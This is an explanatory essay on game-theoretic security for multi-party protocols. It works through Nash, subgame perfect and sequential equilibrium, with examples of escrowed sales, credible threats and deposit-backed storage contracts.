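# Sequential Equilibrium as a Security Notion for Protocols Between Rational Parties

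## What does it mean to trust a protocol because no one gains by cheating?

A protocol is a set of rules that specifies what each of several parties does, in what order, and how each responds to the others. Two strangers who settle a sale through an intermediary follow a protocol, as do the computers that jointly maintain a blockchain, a ledger that no single operator controls. The parties usually have different interests and often do not know one another, so each needs a reason to believe the others will follow the rules.

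People can trust a protocol because cheating cannot succeed. For example, nobody can forge a digital signature in any practical amount of time without the secret key, whatever the forgery would be worth. They can also trust a protocol when cheating is possible but would lose the cheater a deposit or payment worth more than the gain. To make this second argument rigorous, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They model the protocol as a game and prove that following it is an equilibrium, meaning that no player does better by changing course alone.

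*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the basic notion of equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) proposed a stricter test for games that unfold in stages, requiring every decision to be part of the player's best plan for the rest of the game, given explicit beliefs about what the player cannot see. Cryptographers began studying self-interested parties around 2000, when Dodis, Halevi and Rabin presented a protocol that lets two such players do without a trusted mediator. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrencies, credits the three with starting the subfield of rational cryptography.

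### Honest, malicious and rational parties

The behaviour a protocol has to withstand depends on what its designer assumes about the parties using it. An honest party follows the instructions whatever happens. A malicious party, called Byzantine in distributed computing, may do anything, including things that hurt itself. A rational party does whatever maximises its own expected payoff, even if that means deviating from the protocol.

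Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods have changed hands, illustrates the difference between honest, malicious and rational parties. *How general merchandise escrow works*, from Escrow.com, describes the steps. Buyer and seller agree on terms, and the buyer pays the company. The seller ships the goods, and the buyer has a set number of days to inspect them and accept or reject them. If the buyer accepts, the company pays the seller. An honest seller ships what the advertisement described. A malicious seller might ship a brick to harm the buyer, even at a loss. A rational seller ships a brick if that earns more than shipping the goods.

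Cryptographers have traditionally divided parties into the honest and the malicious. Dodis and Rabin point out in *Cryptography and Game Theory* that this leaves honest parties' reasons for complying outside the model, since the analyst simply assumes that they comply. Game theorists instead assume that parties are rational, rather than obedient or malicious without limit. Their problem is harder because they cannot count on anyone to follow the rules without a reason, but easier because, as Katz writes in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, "the protocol need not prevent 'irrational' behavior". *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024), a study of protocols for fair exchange, accordingly accepts that a protocol can be adequate if it works for rational parties, even though an irrational one could break it.

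Real systems probably contain some of each, and some analyses mix the models. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) describes a backup service whose members store one another's files. It assumes that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine and all the rest are selfish. *STAKE* (2026) combines all three types in a protocol that stops people from spending the same digital coins twice. The protocol wins over rational parties with rewards taken from the Byzantine parties' confiscated deposits, so the more rational parties there are, the more Byzantine money has to be at risk. This is counterintuitive, since one might expect rational parties to be easier to manage than Byzantine ones.

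### A sale as a game

To turn a protocol into a game, an analyst must specify the players, the moves open to each, what each can see when it moves, and what each ends up with. For example, suppose a seller offers a used camera for 500 dollars. A working camera is worth 600 to the buyer and 400 to the seller. The seller also owns a second camera of the same model, which is worthless to everyone because it has a fault that appears only after an hour's use.

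The buyer pays an escrow fee of 20. A buyer who rejects the goods gets the price back minus the fee and pays for return shipping, say 30. These are Escrow.com's terms in *If the Buyer returns an item, who pays for shipping?* Suppose also that the seller puts down a deposit of 100 and loses it if a faulty camera comes back. This deposit rule comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold deposits and pay them out by fixed rules. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed an escrow contract of this kind that takes deposits from both sides.

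The players are the seller and the buyer. The escrow company only applies the rules, so it is not a player. The seller moves first and ships one camera or the other. The buyer then either accepts the camera without testing it, or tests it and then accepts or rejects it. Each payoff is the change relative to no sale.

| Seller ships | Buyer's response | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
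| Working camera | Accepts, tested or not | 500 − 400 = 100 | 600 − 500 − 20 = 80 |
| Working camera | Tests, then rejects | 0 | −20 − 30 = −50 |
| Faulty camera | Accepts, tested or not | 500 | −500 − 20 = −520 |
| Faulty camera | Tests, then rejects | −100 | −20 − 30 = −50 |

We can draw this game as a tree that starts at the seller's choice, branches at every move, and ends in tips labeled with the payoffs. Game theorists call a game in this form an extensive-form game.

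When the parcel arrives, the buyer is at one of two points in the tree, "working camera shipped" or "faulty camera shipped", and cannot tell which. These two points form an information set, a group of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. The formal definition in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) requires the same moves to be available at every point in the set, since any difference would let the player tell the points apart. A buyer who tests the camera learns which point they are at, so their information set then contains only that point.

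A strategy is a full plan that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every information set where the player might have to move. The buyer has three information sets (parcel just arrived, test passed, test failed) with two actions at each, which makes eight plans without randomising. The plan has to cover a failed test even if the seller never ships the faulty camera, because the seller decides what to ship by considering what the buyer would do about a fault.

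The buyer cannot see whether the camera in the box is faulty, so it has to compare expected payoffs, which are averages of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the camera is faulty. Accepting the camera untested gives the buyer an expected payoff of 80(1 − *p*) − 520*p*, or 80 − 600*p*. Testing it, and rejecting it if it is faulty, gives 80(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 80 − 130*p*. If one camera in ten is faulty, accepting untested gives 20 and testing gives 67.

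### From best response to a security claim

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. The seller's best response to a buyer who tests and rejects faulty cameras is to ship the working camera, which earns 100 rather than −100. If the buyer never tests, the seller's best response is to ship the faulty one, which earns 500 rather than 100.

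A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Suppose the protocol requires the seller to ship the working camera and the buyer to test it, accepting it if it works and rejecting it if it does not. The seller would lose by changing strategy. The buyer earns 80, would still earn 80 by accepting without testing, and would earn −50 by rejecting a good camera. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the prescribed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

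The general claim has the same shape. Write $s_i^*$ for the strategy that the protocol prescribes to party $i$, $s_{-i}^*$ for what it prescribes to everyone else, and $u_i$ for party $i$'s expected payoff. The protocol is a Nash equilibrium if, for every party $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*).$$

The condition is that no party gains by deviating while the others follow the protocol. Protocol designers often call this property incentive compatibility, as *SettleFL* (2026) does for a system that pays the many participants who jointly train a machine-learning model.

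The claim that no one gains by cheating covers only one deviating party at a time, whereas the standard definitions in cryptography cover several corrupt parties acting together, as *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) points out. The claim also allows ties, where a party does equally well by deviating. The camera buyer gains nothing by testing when the seller is honest, but the equilibrium holds only because the buyer tests anyway. Aiyer and colleagues reasonably assume that parties follow the protocol in a tie, because deviating takes some effort.

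*An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) requires every deviation to lower the deviating party's payoff by at least some fixed amount, because a party with too little at stake may have reasons to cheat that the payoffs leave out. The inequality also compares whole plans, and a plan may include an empty threat, which the player would not want to carry out if the moment came. Stricter notions, from subgame perfection to sequential equilibrium, rule such plans out. The camera buyer's threat to reject is credible, since the buyer loses 50 by returning a faulty camera and 520 by keeping it.

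### What the claim takes for granted

A proof of equilibrium is about a model of the protocol. It applies to the actual protocol only if the model's payoffs are the parties' real payoffs, the game tree contains every move they can make, and each party maximises its payoff and expects the others to do the same. Later sections examine these premises one by one, but the camera sale already gives some idea of how easily each can fail.

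The table leaves out the hour that the buyer spends on the test. If that hour is worth 10 dollars, a buyer who trusts the seller earns 70 by testing and 80 by not testing. The buyer stops testing, the seller then ships the faulty camera, and the honest outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, the seller ships a faulty camera about once in 47 sales and the buyer tests two parcels in three. Raising the deposit from 100 to 1,000 would let the buyer test only about one parcel in four, but the seller would cheat just as often, because the rate of cheating depends on the buyer's costs and not on the seller's. *SettleFL* has the same difficulty, since the one deviation that still tempts a participant is to skip the checking and save its cost.

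Other payoffs arise outside the protocol. *Slow and Steady* (Avarikioti, Karakostas and colleagues, 2026) lists what analysts of blockchains have counted so far: rewards, profits after costs, a party's share relative to the others, deposits and penalties, and bribes from outside. The paper studies another source of income. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions can insert or reorder some of them to profit from what users are about to do, and the ledger's rules do not control that money. Katz doubts more generally that a designer can always know what the parties want. Even using expected payoffs assumes that people care only about averages and not about risk, which Katz calls generally unrealistic.

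Leaving a move out of the model can do as much damage as leaving out a cost. In the camera game, a buyer who owns a broken camera of the same model could keep the good one, send back the broken one and demand a refund. That would bring in 550 instead of 80, but the game tree doesn't include this move. Schwartzbach's tree does. In it, a party that disputes a sale must put down a wager, the other side may match it, and an arbiter who sometimes errs picks the winner. For a price of 500 and an arbiter who is wrong one time in ten, the wager has to be between about 56 and 4,500. Below that range a cheat would gamble on the arbiter making a mistake, and above it an honest seller would not dare to contest a false complaint. No wager works unless the arbiter is right more often than wrong.

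Bitcoin research faces the same problem on a larger scale. Miners, the computers that compete to add blocks to the Bitcoin ledger, do best by following the rules as long as their share of the total computing power stays below some threshold. Kiayias and colleagues placed that threshold between 0.308 and 0.455, but their model simplified the actions available to miners and assumed that all honest miners side with the honest branch in a tie. *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (2026) gives miners more actions and lets some honest miners side with the deviating miner. It bounds the threshold to within three ten-millionths for each of a million combinations of tie-breaking behaviour. The extra actions matter because a proof for the smaller set of actions does not cover a miner who has the larger set.

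This kind of trust also depends on the parties being rational. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their analysis does not cover someone willing to lose money to hurt the other side, and Katz notes that it is unclear how far most people's behaviour is rational. Each party must also take the others' rationality into account. As Dodis and Rabin explain, game theorists treat rationality as common knowledge, meaning that the parties are rational, know that the others are, and use that knowledge when they decide.

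In the original camera game, which has no testing cost, a seller who thinks this buyer tests only half the time expects 200 from the faulty camera and 100 from the working one. A perfectly rational seller with that belief cheats, even though the honest outcome is an equilibrium. Katz adds that when a game has several equilibria, it is unclear which one the parties will settle on, or whether they can agree on one at all. Aiyer and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all rational parties will follow a protocol if it is a Nash equilibrium.

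## Why is a Nash equilibrium not enough when a protocol has several stages?

The assumption that rational parties will follow any Nash equilibrium is weakest when the protocol runs in stages. The Nash condition treats plans as fixed before anyone moves, but a party can reconsider when its turn comes. It may then not want to carry out a response the other parties were counting on.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

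Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an example with two moves, both visible. An incumbent firm has a market to itself and earns 300. A second firm decides whether to enter, at a cost of 10. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, so that each firm takes in 50, or start a price war in which neither takes in anything. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (0, 300) if the entrant stays out, (40, 50) if it enters and the incumbent shares, and (−10, 0) if it enters and the incumbent fights.

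Entering and sharing is a Nash equilibrium. There is also a second one, in which the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The entrant has no reason to change, because it would get −10 rather than 0 by entering. The incumbent has no reason to change either, because it earns 300 whatever it plans if nobody enters. But the plan to fight is an empty threat. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it would share. An entrant who thinks one step ahead will ignore the threat.

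If play never reaches some point in the game tree, every ending beyond that point has probability zero, so changing a player's plan there doesn't change that player's expected payoff. The Nash condition therefore ensures sensible behaviour only at information sets that play reaches with positive probability, as van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*. Game theorists call these information sets on-path and the rest off-path.

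*Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) describes the same problem in terms of the players' expectations. Each player can hold an irrational expectation that makes the other's behaviour look rational. The entrant stays out because it expects a price war, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning one because it expects the entrant to stay out.

### Reasoning backwards

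The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out this problem in 1965 and proposed a stricter test, now known as subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the tree that could be a game in its own right. Bonanno (2018), in *Game Theory*, defines it by starting from a point that is alone in its information set and drawing an oval around that point and everything after it. The part inside is a subgame if the oval does not cut through any information set. If it does cut through one, some player inside the oval cannot rule out being at a point outside it, so the part inside does not describe that player's situation. The whole tree is always a subgame, and any smaller one is called a proper subgame.

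A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every proper subgame. When every move is visible, each decision point starts a subgame, and the condition becomes the Nash inequality applied at each of them. Write $u_i(\cdot \mid x)$ for party $i$'s expected payoff from point $x$ onwards. Then for every party $i$, every point $x$ at which it moves, and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

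$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^* \mid x) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^* \mid x).$$

An analyst finds such an equilibrium by working from the end of the tree to the start, solving the smallest subgame, replacing it with the payoffs of its equilibrium, and repeating. In the market example, the incumbent decides last, and it shares. The entrant then chooses between 0 for staying out and 40 for entering, so it enters. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium if players may randomise.

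The method also shows how a party can make a threat credible. Rasmusen analyses lawsuits brought only to extract a settlement. Suppose filing costs the plaintiff 5, a trial costs the plaintiff another 30 and the defendant 40, and the expected award is 20. If the defendant refuses to settle, the plaintiff ends with −5 by giving up and −15 by going to trial, so the plaintiff gives up. The defendant foresees this and refuses any settlement, so the plaintiff never files.

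If the plaintiff instead pays the lawyer's 30 in advance, with no refund, giving up means −35 while a trial still means −15, so the threat of a trial is credible. The defendant, who would lose 60 at trial, will pay up to 60 to avoid it. A plaintiff who demands the full 60 makes a profit of 25 from a suit that was not worth pursuing. Whether a threat is credible depends on what the threatening party still stands to gain or lose when it is time to carry out the threat, and an earlier payment can change that.

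Some theorists doubt that backward reasoning is sound, because it assumes that everyone will act rationally from any point onwards, including points that play could reach only through an irrational move. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the objection with a game in which the first player can take 3 at once, or continue and get at most 2. If the second player ever gets to move, the first has already acted irrationally, so it is unclear why the second should count on the first being rational later. They answer that backward reasoning is best understood as a test of whether a player could gain by deviating. If no rational player would deviate, what follows the deviation matters little. This answer works less well for protocols in which some parties may be malicious or run faulty software, since those parties do make moves that no rational player would.

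### A hidden move defeats the test

In 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten wrote that his 1965 definition did not remove every difficulty with unreached parts of a game. He called his earlier use of "perfect" premature and renamed the concept "subgame perfect".

A small trading game shows the difficulty. A seller can stay out of the market, ship a good item or ship a faulty one. A buyer who receives a parcel cannot tell whether the item is good or faulty, and either releases the payment or blocks it.

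| Seller | Buyer | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | (does not move) | 1 | 1 |
| Ships good item | Releases | 3 | 3 |
| Ships good item | Blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Ships faulty item | Releases | 2 | 1 |
| Ships faulty item | Blocks | −1 | 0 |

Shipping the good item and releasing the payment is a Nash equilibrium, and the best outcome for both. But "stay out, block" is also a Nash equilibrium. If the buyer blocks, the seller gets 1 by staying out, 0 by shipping the good item and −1 by shipping the faulty one. If the seller stays out, the buyer gets 1 whatever they planned to do. Staying out remains a best response for the seller as long as the buyer blocks with probability at least 2/3.

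"Stay out, block" is also subgame perfect, because it is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and the game has no other subgame. After the seller's move, only the buyer decides, at either "good item shipped" or "faulty item shipped". These two points belong to the same information set, so a subgame can't start at either one without splitting that set.

Yet the buyer's threat is as empty as the incumbent's. Once the parcel arrives, releasing gives the buyer 3 rather than 0 if the item is good, and 1 rather than 0 if it is faulty. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the buyer does not need to know whether the item is good. Bonanno analyses a similar case and explains how such a choice can be part of a Nash equilibrium. It is always worse once the player has to make it, but planning it does not lower the player's payoff if the player never has to move.

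The seller would never ship the faulty item, because shipping the good one pays more whether the buyer releases (3 against 2) or blocks (0 against −1). Yet the bad equilibrium survives subgame perfection only because the faulty item is an option. Without it, the buyer would know what is in the parcel, the buyer's decision would be a proper subgame, and subgame perfection would rule out the threat.

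The result also depends on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose the seller first decides whether to ship and then, in a separate step, which item to ship. The parties have the same choices as before, but a proper subgame now starts at the seller's second step. Its only equilibrium is to ship the good item and release the payment, so subgame perfection now rules out "stay out, block". Van Damme makes the same point with a similar pair of games.

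An analyst cannot always make the test work by redrawing the tree. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest a variant in which chance first decides which of the first player's two options gives that player the higher payoff, and only that player learns the result. In the trading game, the seller would know something about its stock or costs that the buyer does not. Splitting the seller's choice into two steps no longer creates a subgame, because the buyer's information set contains nodes from both results of the chance event.

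Subgame perfection can fail to check a decision even when the player making it knows exactly what has happened so far. *Taming selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025) studies a three-player game that Selten designed to show this. Player 1 can pass the final decision to player 3 or give the move to player 2. Player 2 can end the game, with a payoff of 1 for each player, or pass the decision to player 3. If the decision reaches player 3, they choose left or right without knowing who passed it on.

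In one equilibrium, player 1 passes to player 3, who goes right, and the payoffs are 3, 2 and 2. This equilibrium depends on player 2 planning to end the game if given the move. But if player 2 did get the move and expected player 3 to go right, player 2 would earn 4 by passing and only 1 by ending the game. Player 1 would also earn 4, and so should give player 2 the move. Player 2's decision does not start a subgame, because player 3 cannot tell whether player 1 or player 2 passed.

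The remedy is to apply Kreps and Wilson's test of sequential rationality at every information set, whether or not a subgame starts there. This immediately rules out blocking in the trading game.

A player's best action usually depends on where they are in the information set. If the buyer lost 1 by releasing payment for a faulty item, instead of gaining 1, releasing would be best only if the chance of a fault were below three in four. When the seller's strategy is to stay out, it does not determine this chance, so the definition has to include the buyer's beliefs. Even when every information set is tested, the equilibria can depend on how the tree is drawn. Hillas and Kohlberg give two trees that they regard as strategically identical, but only one has a sequential equilibrium in which the first player stops immediately.

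### Why protocols are especially exposed

Computer scientists already use subgame perfection to study protocols. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) defines it as requiring that the players' plans still form a Nash equilibrium after any possible history. This works well when everyone can see the history, but in many protocols they cannot, because parties encrypt messages, submit sealed bids, hold private keys and may act at the same moment. Game theorists represent simultaneous moves as hidden ones, by letting one party move first and putting the other's possible positions in a single information set. Rasmusen notes that when players have different information, the whole game is often the only subgame. Subgame perfection then adds nothing to the Nash condition.

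Protocols also tend to depend on off-path behaviour, because designers deter cheating with penalties that nobody should have to impose. Suppose a client pays an operator to store a file, and the operator leaves a deposit of 100 in a smart contract. If the operator is honest, it earns 50 and the client gains 80. The operator could instead delete the file and earn 90, or keep it on a failing disk and earn 70. Either way, the client finds the file gone, cannot tell why, and loses 20. If the client proves the loss to the contract, the operator loses its deposit, but the client spends 30 on the proof and gets nothing back.

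"Store honestly, complain if the file is gone" is a Nash equilibrium. Cheating would leave the operator with −10 or −30 instead of 50, and when the operator is honest, the client gets 80 whatever it plans to do about a loss. If the operator makes a single choice among its three options, the equilibrium is also subgame perfect, for the same reason as in the trading game. But a client whose file is gone would get −50 by complaining and −20 by keeping quiet, so it would keep quiet. A rational operator who understands this deletes the file.

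This protocol would pass both tests and still fail to protect anyone. The designer can repair it by paying the client 40 out of the confiscated deposit. Complaining then leaves the client with −10 rather than −20, so the client will complain, and the operator does best to store the file. (This assumes that the client cannot fake a loss.)

A smart contract does remove some empty threats. Rasmusen observes that a threat becomes credible if the party making it can bind itself in advance, and a contract that confiscates a deposit by fixed rules does this. The contract has no payoff of its own and cannot depart from those rules. But the contract in the example acts only after somebody submits proof, and that person needs a reason to submit it. The threat may also be empty because producing the proof takes more computing power than the client has.

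A designer is unlikely to discover such a flaw by watching the protocol run. As long as operators store files honestly, perhaps out of habit, no client has to decide whether to complain, and no one pays the 40 that makes complaining worthwhile.

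## What is a sequential equilibrium, and how is one checked?

To judge an off-path decision, a player needs some belief about how play got there. Kreps and Wilson therefore test strategies and beliefs together. A sequential equilibrium specifies what every player does and believes at every information set, including those that play never reaches. The strategies must be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs must be ones that the strategies could give rise to.

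### The definition

A belief system $\mu$ gives each point $x$ in an information set a probability $\mu(x)$, which is how likely the player thinks it is to be at $x$ on reaching that set. These probabilities add up to 1 within the set. The buyer in the trading game has one information set with two points, so its belief can be described by the probability $q$ that the parcel contains the faulty item. A set of strategies $s$ and a belief system $\mu$ together form an assessment, $(s, \mu)$.

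With beliefs in place, an analyst can calculate an expected payoff at an information set. Let $u_i(s \mid x)$ be party $i$'s expected payoff from point $x$ onwards, as in the definition of subgame perfection. Party $i$'s expected payoff at information set $I$ is

$$u_i(s, \mu \mid I) = \sum_{x \in I} \mu(x)\, u_i(s \mid x).$$

The party averages what it would get from each point, weighted by its beliefs. In the trading game, a buyer who releases the payment expects 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3 − 2*q*.

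An assessment $(s^*, \mu^*)$ is sequentially rational if, for every party $i$, every information set $I$ at which it moves, and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*, \mu^* \mid I) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*, \mu^* \mid I).$$

This is the Nash inequality applied at every information set. At each one, the party to move cannot expect to gain by changing the rest of its plan, given its beliefs and the others' strategies.

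Under sequential rationality alone, a player could justify many odd responses by choosing convenient beliefs, so Kreps and Wilson also require beliefs to be consistent with the strategies. On the equilibrium path, beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of reaching a point by the probability of reaching its information set. If the seller ships the good item nine times in ten and the faulty one otherwise, *q* is 1/10. But if the seller always stays out, the rule gives zero divided by zero, so it doesn't determine *q*.

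Kreps and Wilson get around this by letting every player tremble, which means playing each unintended action with a small probability. Game theorists call strategies fully mixed if they give every action a positive probability. With fully mixed strategies, play has some chance of reaching every information set, so Bayes' rule always gives an answer. Write $P_s(x)$ for the probability that play reaches $x$ under strategies $s$, and $P_s(I)$ for the probability that it reaches any point in $I$. An assessment $(s^*, \mu^*)$ is consistent if there is a sequence of fully mixed strategies $s^1, s^2, \dots$ with beliefs

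$$\mu^n(x) = \frac{P_{s^n}(x)}{P_{s^n}(I)} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in every } I, \qquad \text{such that} \quad (s^n, \mu^n) \to (s^*, \mu^*).$$

The beliefs are what players would conclude from Bayes' rule if everyone made mistakes, in the limit as the mistakes become vanishingly rare. Suppose the seller means to stay out, but ships the good item by mistake with probability ε and the faulty one with probability 3ε. Then *q* is 3/4 however small ε is, so a buyer can consistently believe that an unexpected parcel is faulty with probability 3/4.

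A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent.

In the trading game, consistency allows any belief about an unexpected parcel, because the probabilities of the seller's two mistakes can be in any ratio. It restricts beliefs more in larger games, where a single set of trembles has to account for all of them. An early edition of Bonanno's *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) works through a game with two successive unreached information sets. The player at the earlier set assigns probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 to its two points and then picks between two actions at random. The player at the later set has to assign 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 to its three points, because the routes to them have probabilities in the ratio 1 : 3 : 3.

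Beliefs in separate parts of the tree can also constrain each other. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, solve a game of this kind. Player 1 goes left or right. Player 2 cannot see that move, and either ends the game or plays up or down. Player 3 sees player 1's move but not whether player 2 played up or down. If player 2 plans to end the game but player 3 gets to move anyway, player 3 must assign the same probabilities to up and down after a left move as after a right move, because player 2 made its mistake without knowing player 1's move.

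Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024) point out in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* that consistency depends only on the shape of the tree, not on the payoffs. A mistake that would greatly reduce a player's payoff therefore counts as much as a harmless one. According to Cao and Dang, Kreps thought that "a lot of bodies are buried" in the definition. Whether consistency is the right restriction is a separate question, and Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, corrected a claim about consistency in the 1982 paper.

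### Checking a set of strategies

An analyst can check whether given strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium in four steps.

1. Write down a strategy for every party, covering every information set. For a protocol, this means the prescribed steps plus each party's response to every possible deviation.
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute the beliefs at the information sets that play reaches.
3. Choose trembles, and compute the beliefs they produce at the other information sets as the trembles shrink to zero.
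4. At each information set, use these beliefs to compare the prescribed action with the alternatives.

If step 4 fails at an off-path information set, the analyst can return to step 3 and try other trembles. One choice that works is enough to prove that the strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium, but proving that they do not requires ruling out every consistent belief.

The first strategies to check in the trading game are "ship good, release". The buyer always receives a good item, so *q* is 0. This belief is consistent because, if the seller stays out with probability ε and ships the faulty item with probability ε, the chance that a parcel contains the faulty item is ε/(1 − ε), which shrinks to 0 as ε does. The buyer gets 3 by releasing the payment and 0 by blocking it. The seller gets 3 by shipping the good item, 2 by shipping the faulty one and 1 by staying out. Neither party gains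 by changing its action, so the strategies form a sequential equilibrium.

Under "stay out, block", no parcel ever arrives, so *q* can be anything from 0 to 1. Blocking gives the buyer 0, and releasing gives 3 − 2*q*, which is at least 1. Blocking is worse under every belief, so no choice of trembles can make these strategies a sequential equilibrium. Blocking only some of the time fails for the same reason. The buyer therefore has to release the payment, and the seller's best response is to ship the good item, so the trading game has exactly one sequential equilibrium.

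The result changes if the buyer loses 1 by paying for a faulty item, because blocking is then best whenever *q* is at least 3/4. If the seller is three times as likely to ship the faulty item by mistake as the good one, *q* is exactly 3/4. "Stay out, block" is now part of a sequential equilibrium, and so is "ship good, release". There is also a family of equilibria in which *q* is exactly 3/4, the seller stays out, and the buyer would release the payment up to a third of the time. Cao and Dang list all the sequential equilibria of a textbook game with the same shape and find the same three kinds. Showing that honest behaviour is part of a sequential equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out other sequential equilibria with bad outcomes.

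The procedure also shows the flaw in the file-storage protocol. The client's off-path information set contains two points, "file deleted" and "disk failed". Without a reward, complaining is worse than keeping quiet at both points, so "complain" fails the check whatever the client believes. The reward of 40 makes complaining better at both, so it passes under any belief and the designer does not have to defend any particular trembles.

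### Why one change at a time is enough

Step 4 compares single actions, although sequential rationality is defined by comparing whole plans. Checking single actions is enough because of the one-shot deviation principle, which rules out gains from combining several changes when none would help on its own. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth proved the principle for sequential rationality in 1996, and Graf and colleagues restate it: if an assessment is consistent, and no player can gain at any information set by changing only its action there, then the assessment is a sequential equilibrium.

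To see why, suppose that a plan with several changes does better than the prescribed strategy from information set *I* onwards. After the last change, the player goes back to the prescribed strategy. That change does not help on its own, so the player can undo it without losing anything. The change before it is now the last one, and the player can undo that too. Eventually only the change at *I* is left, and it does not help either, so the plan was no better than the prescribed strategy.

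This argument depends on consistency, because the player makes a later change at one information set but evaluates the whole plan from *I*. For the argument to work, if undoing the change is harmless under the later beliefs, it must also be harmless under the beliefs at *I*. This holds when the later beliefs are the earlier ones updated by Bayes' rule.

Graf and colleagues give an example in which a player's plan passes every single-action test, yet the player already prefers a different plan when it makes its first move. The player moves twice, and its beliefs at the second move do not follow from its beliefs at the first. Under the later beliefs, the planned second action is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 0, so the plan passes the test there. Under the earlier beliefs, switching to the alternative would raise the player's expected payoff from 1 to 2.

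The camera sale shows how much work the principle saves. The buyer has three information sets and eight plans, so a direct check at the start of the game would compare the prescribed plan with seven others. With the one-shot principle, the whole game takes four comparisons:

| Information set | Prescribed action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses what to ship | Ship working camera: 100 | Ship faulty camera: −100 |
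| Buyer receives the parcel | Test: 80 | Accept untested: 80 |
| Test passed | Accept: 80 | Reject: −50 |
| Test failed | Reject: −50 | Accept: −520 |

The prescribed action is at least as good in every row. A buyer who finds a fault knows exactly which node of the tree has been reached, so the only off-path belief assigns probability 1 to that node. The honest behaviour is therefore a sequential equilibrium, although the tie in the second row makes it fragile. The one-shot test saves more work in longer protocols. A party with twenty yes-or-no decisions has more than a million plans, but the test needs only twenty comparisons for that party.

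The principle also covers players who randomise. Cao and Dang prove that a consistent assessment is a sequential equilibrium exactly when no player gives positive probability to an action that has a lower expected payoff than another action at the same information set. A player who mixes two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from both.

### Existence, and a version without beliefs

Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequential equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Perfect recall means that players forget nothing, so two points can belong to the same information set only if the player has had the same experience on the way to both, including its own earlier actions. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, notes that Selten regarded games without perfect recall as badly specified models. A protocol party that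 keeps a complete log has perfect recall.

Kreps and Wilson derived the existence of sequential equilibria from Selten's earlier proof that every such game has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which is a stricter notion. The theorem is of little use to a protocol designer, who needs the protocol's own instructions to be an equilibrium, because it shows only that some equilibrium exists.

Kreps and Wilson also found an equivalent definition that does without beliefs. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, restate it because it suits their work on players with limited computing power. Call a strategy a δ-best response if no other strategy would earn the player more than δ extra. In a game with perfect recall, strategies $s^*$ belong to a sequential equilibrium if and only if there are fully mixed strategies $s^1, s^2, \dots$ converging to $s^*$, and numbers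 $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ shrinking to 0, such that

$$s_i^n \text{ is a } \delta_n\text{-best response to } s_{-i}^n, \text{ given that play has reached } I,$$

for every party $i$ and every information set $I$ at which it moves.

When the strategies are fully mixed, play can reach every information set, so the strategies determine the probabilities of the points in each set and beliefs need not be specified separately. The remaining claim is that the players come close to best responses while everyone makes rare mistakes, and that they come closer as the mistakes become rarer.

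In the trading game, suppose the seller ships the good item with probability 1 − 2ε and takes each of the other two actions with probability ε, while the buyer blocks with probability ε. The seller and the buyer each lose less than 3ε on average from their own mistakes. Both losses shrink to zero with ε, so "ship good, release" passes. For "stay out, block", a buyer who has received a parcel and blocks with probability 1 − ε loses at least 1 − ε compared with releasing. This lower bound approaches 1 as ε shrinks, whatever the seller's trembles, so "stay out, block" fails.

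### Stricter and looser notions

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* proves that every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, and therefore also a Nash equilibrium. The converse is false. In the original trading game, "stay out, block" is a Nash equilibrium and subgame perfect, because neither condition tests the buyer's decision, but it is not a sequential equilibrium.

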